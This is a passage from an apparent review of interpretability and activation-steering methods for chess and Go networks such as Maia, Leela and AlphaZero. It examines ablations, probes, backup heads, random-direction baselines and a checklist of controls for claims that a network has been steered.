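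The second control checked whether edits changed the network's recommended move. They rarely did, although they often moved the value output to a different bucket. Suppose the network gives its three best moves winning chances of 62%, 55% and 40%, and an edit lowers each by 8 percentage points. All three may land in new buckets, but the network still plays the first. An edit that makes the king look less safe could easily have this effect. That might be enough for studying how the network evaluates positions, but not for steering its play.

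The probe and the edits also peaked at different layers, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version. Davis and colleagues found a similar gap in their chess language model, where the edits worked well, so the gap doesn't prove that the pin edit failed. But it could mean that the probe detects something different from what the edit changes.

### The head that seemed to detect forks

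The second investigation is an informal series of three forum posts about the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers with eight attention heads each. The experimenter set it to imitate very strong players and looked for where the network recognises a knight fork, a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. In every test position, a knight attacked the king and queen from a square where the opponent couldn't capture it.

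In about 92% of 500 forks, the logit lens showed the forking move's logit first passing 2.5 just after the attention step in layer 5 (counting from 0). The second-best move's logit first passed that threshold there in only about 18% of positions.

Ablating head 5 in that layer lowered the fork's logit by an average of 2.9 across 100 positions, while ablating any other head in the layer changed it by at most 0.14. Unlike the pin edit, removing head 5 often changed the move. The fork stopped being the top move in 62 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other single head in the layer was removed.

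Every fork in the sample was also a knight move, so the head that looked like a "fork detector" may have been responding to knight moves more generally. In an earlier control, the experimenter deleted the enemy queen so that the knight only gave check, and about 70% of the moves still passed the threshold at the same step. This suggested that forks alone did not explain the result, so the third post tested other kinds of move.

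| Type of move | Number tested | Change in the move's logit without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 100 | −2.9 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | 250 | +0.10 |
| Knight attack on a queen, no real threat | 400 | +0.56 |
| Knight attack on a rook, no real threat | 400 | +0.13 |
| Good knight move that attacks something | – | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | – | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that attacks something | – | +0.27 |
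| Bad quiet knight move | – | +0.78 |

A positive number means that the head had been lowering the move's score. Removing the head made almost no difference to pawn forks, which use the same tactic with a different piece. The experimenter concluded that the head assesses knight moves in general, and that its most distinctive function is to suppress those that are both quiet and bad.

The pawn forks are good evidence against the original label. The new label is more tentative, partly because Maia-3's own output determined which moves counted as good or bad. A good move was the one the network ranked first, and a bad move ranked low and had a probability of at most 2%. Any component that strongly influences knight moves will therefore tend to have raised the good moves and lowered the bad ones, whatever it responds to. This selection effect doesn't easily explain why the head suppresses quiet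 bad moves more than attacking ones. But the head's largest effect by far is its support for forks, so "mostly suppresses" can only refer to the number of moves affected. The work is also exploratory, since it covers one small network at high skill settings and the experimenter revised the rules for sorting moves along the way.

The last four rows show how an average can hide a component's effect. In an equal mix of those four types of move, the average effect of removing the head would be +0.02, so the head would seem to do nothing.

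Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result applies only to the distribution of inputs used to produce it. They recommend small variations for finding a component and a wide range of inputs for confirming what it does. The first two posts mainly used small variations. Testing on knight forks was a sensible way to find the head, but it couldn't show whether the head responded to the fork or to the knight.

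### Damage and compensation

The pin edit could also have put the network in the kind of unnatural state that McGrath and colleagues feared. On a board without a pin, the added signal contradicts the network's information about where the pieces stand, so the value might change because of the pin signal or because of the contradiction.

Some measures can improve when an intervention merely damages the network. Suppose a researcher tries to restore the right move on a corrupted board and measures the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of the wrong move. Before the edit, the right move has 5% and the wrong one 80%, so the measure is log(0.05/0.80) = −2.8. An edit that merely confuses the network might leave the right move at 5%, lower the wrong one to 20% and spread the rest over other moves. The measure then rises to −1.4, halfway to the zero it would reach if the two moves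 were equally likely, although the right move is no more probable than before. Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour this kind of measure, but for this reason they advise checking the score of each answer separately.

Conversely, an intervention can make a component seem less important than it is because other components make up for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in language models, which normally don't perform a task but take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head in a chess network normally adds 2 to the log odds of a move, a backup of that strength would reduce the visible loss to 0.6. Starting from 50%, the move's probability would then fall to 35% instead of 12%.

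Backup components can also make a test of sufficiency misleading. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, copying activations from an uncorrupted run into one of them restores the behaviour, even if the network normally relies on the other. Similarly, an added steering signal may work through a route that the network doesn't usually use, so successful steering doesn't prove that the route matters in normal play.

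Ablation also doesn't show how a component acts. Removing Maia-3's head changes what layers 6 and 7 receive, so the loss of 2.9 combines the head's direct contribution with the response of those layers. Path patching, which the posts didn't use, can separate the two because it lets an edit reach only one chosen later component.

### Directions that accompany a concept

Jiao and colleagues compared their edits to Maia-2 with random features, and Davis and colleagues compared their board edits with random vectors. This control is necessary but weaker than it appears, because nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the concept vector. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.036 for Leela's vectors of 768 numbers. Outperforming random directions is therefore little evidence that the concept vector would outperform a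 direction that partly overlaps with it.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared other directions with one meant to stop a language model from agreeing with users who are wrong. Random directions that disturbed unrelated answers by the same amount produced 26.5% of the intended direction's effect on average. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the intended one produced 73%, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. A large effect therefore didn't require a direction close to the intended one.

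An experimenter who tries only one random direction can't be sure that it gives a neutral baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points compared with no edit, though the intended direction still did much better.

A closely related concept is often a better comparison than a random direction, as with the pin placebo. *The king token*, a forum post about a small chess transformer, describes a direction that seemed to represent king safety but mostly tracked whether the king was in check. A king in check is usually less safe, so the two labels fit many of the same positions. Comparing the direction with a random one would not have revealed the mistake, but testing it on quiet positions with an exposed king would have, because the two labels differ there.

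A direction can also reflect the result of a choice without affecting the choice. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) showed this with a network that could reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. The usual method subtracts average activations on one route from those on the other. At the square where the routes split, the network has the same input whichever way it goes next, so the difference there is zero and the vector comes entirely from later squares. The network took the upper route 43% of the time without an edit, 41% with this vector added, and 82% with a vector built from the choice itself.

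The same problem might affect the new concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero. Their vectors separate positions along a preferred line from positions along a rejected one, after the two lines diverge. Such a vector may indicate where a plan leads even if intervening with it cannot make AlphaZero start that plan.

### Controls for a claim of steering

Several of the controls below need a measure of how much an edit disturbs play. A common one is the KL divergence between the move probabilities before the edit, p, and after it, q:

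KL = Σ p(move) · log(p(move)/q(move))

The KL divergence between the network's move probabilities before and after an edit is zero if the edit doesn't change them. Changing the probabilities of two moves from 50–50 to 71–29 gives a KL of about 0.1. Comparing edits with equal KL is fairer than comparing edits of equal length, because the network may be far more sensitive to one direction than to another.

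A claim to have steered a chess or Go network should pass these controls:

1. The experimenter fixes the direction, layer and strength in advance and tests them on new positions.
2. The intended move becomes the top move more often, and doesn't merely gain probability.
3. The edit does better than many random directions with the same KL on unrelated positions.
4. It does better than directions for related concepts.
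5. Subtracting the direction has the opposite effect.
6. The edit doesn't produce the intended move where that move is a mistake, and ordinary play remains sound.

The last control, testing an edit on paired cases that call for opposite responses, is the most likely to expose a crude edit. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-agreement direction on pairs of prompts in which the user was wrong in one and right in the other. The edit improved answers to the mistaken user in all four combinations of model and measure, but in three of them it also worsened answers to the correct user, as if the edit had simply made the model disagree more. A chess version would use pairs of nearly identical boards, where a knight fork wins on one and loses the knight on the other.

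A direction can pass the controls without being the network's own representation of the concept. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering vectors for language models had an average effect of 0.124, while random vectors of the same length had almost none. It cautions, however, that the steering vectors need not be unique representations of the behaviour.

### The controls applied to forks, pins and skewers

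Poupart and colleagues also steered Maia-1500, one of the original Maia networks, on puzzles with forks, pins and skewers. A skewer resembles a pin, but the more valuable piece stands in front. For each motif, they took 40 puzzles, calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the probability of the solution, and averaged the results into one vector. They scaled each vector to give a KL divergence of about 0.1.

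The experiment passes the first control because the test puzzles were new and the intervention strength was set using the KL target rather than the puzzle scores. The log probability of the right move rose by 0.403 on average, which makes the move about 1.5 times as likely (e^0.403 ≈ 1.5). Five repetitions gave nearly the same result.

For the second control, the paper reports only the probability of the right move, not how often it became the top move. Poupart and colleagues say that their measure captures tactical preference, not playing strength.

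The chess experiment did not include the third control, an edit in a random direction, although the authors used one in a football simulation. There, a random edit left completed passes at about 6 per match, while the steering vector raised them to about 30. This makes it less likely that a random edit would produce the effect seen in chess, but it doesn't replace running the control there.

The paper doesn't test the fourth control directly, for instance by applying the pin vector alone to fork puzzles, but it does measure the effect of adding all three vectors together. For small edits, KL grows roughly with the square of the strength, so three vectors with unrelated effects should give a combined KL of about 0.3, and three identical ones about 0.9. The measured value was 0.69, so the vectors seem to have much in common.

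With all three vectors active, the average gain doubled to 0.804, and every motif gained at least about 1.5 times as much as it did with only its own vector. Poupart and colleagues see this as compatible objectives reinforcing each other. All three vectors could also mostly encourage something general, such as forcing moves, which would help with any tactical puzzle. Part of the improvement must also come from the stronger intervention, since a KL of 0.69 is enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 93–7. Comparing the combination with a single vector at the same KL would show how much of the improvement comes from strength alone.

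The chess experiments lack the fifth and sixth controls. The authors report no results for subtracting the vectors. Every test position is a puzzle in which the tactic works, so a network that had started to attempt forks too often would still score well.

An edit in the first of the network's six blocks gave a gain of 0.417, compared with 0.152 in the last block and 0.093 in the part that scores moves. The vectors therefore seem to work mainly through the computation that follows the edit, unlike the Maia-2 edit, which came just before the output. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed vector can make Maia-1500 more likely to find the solution to a tactical puzzle, but not yet that the fork vector is specifically related to forks.
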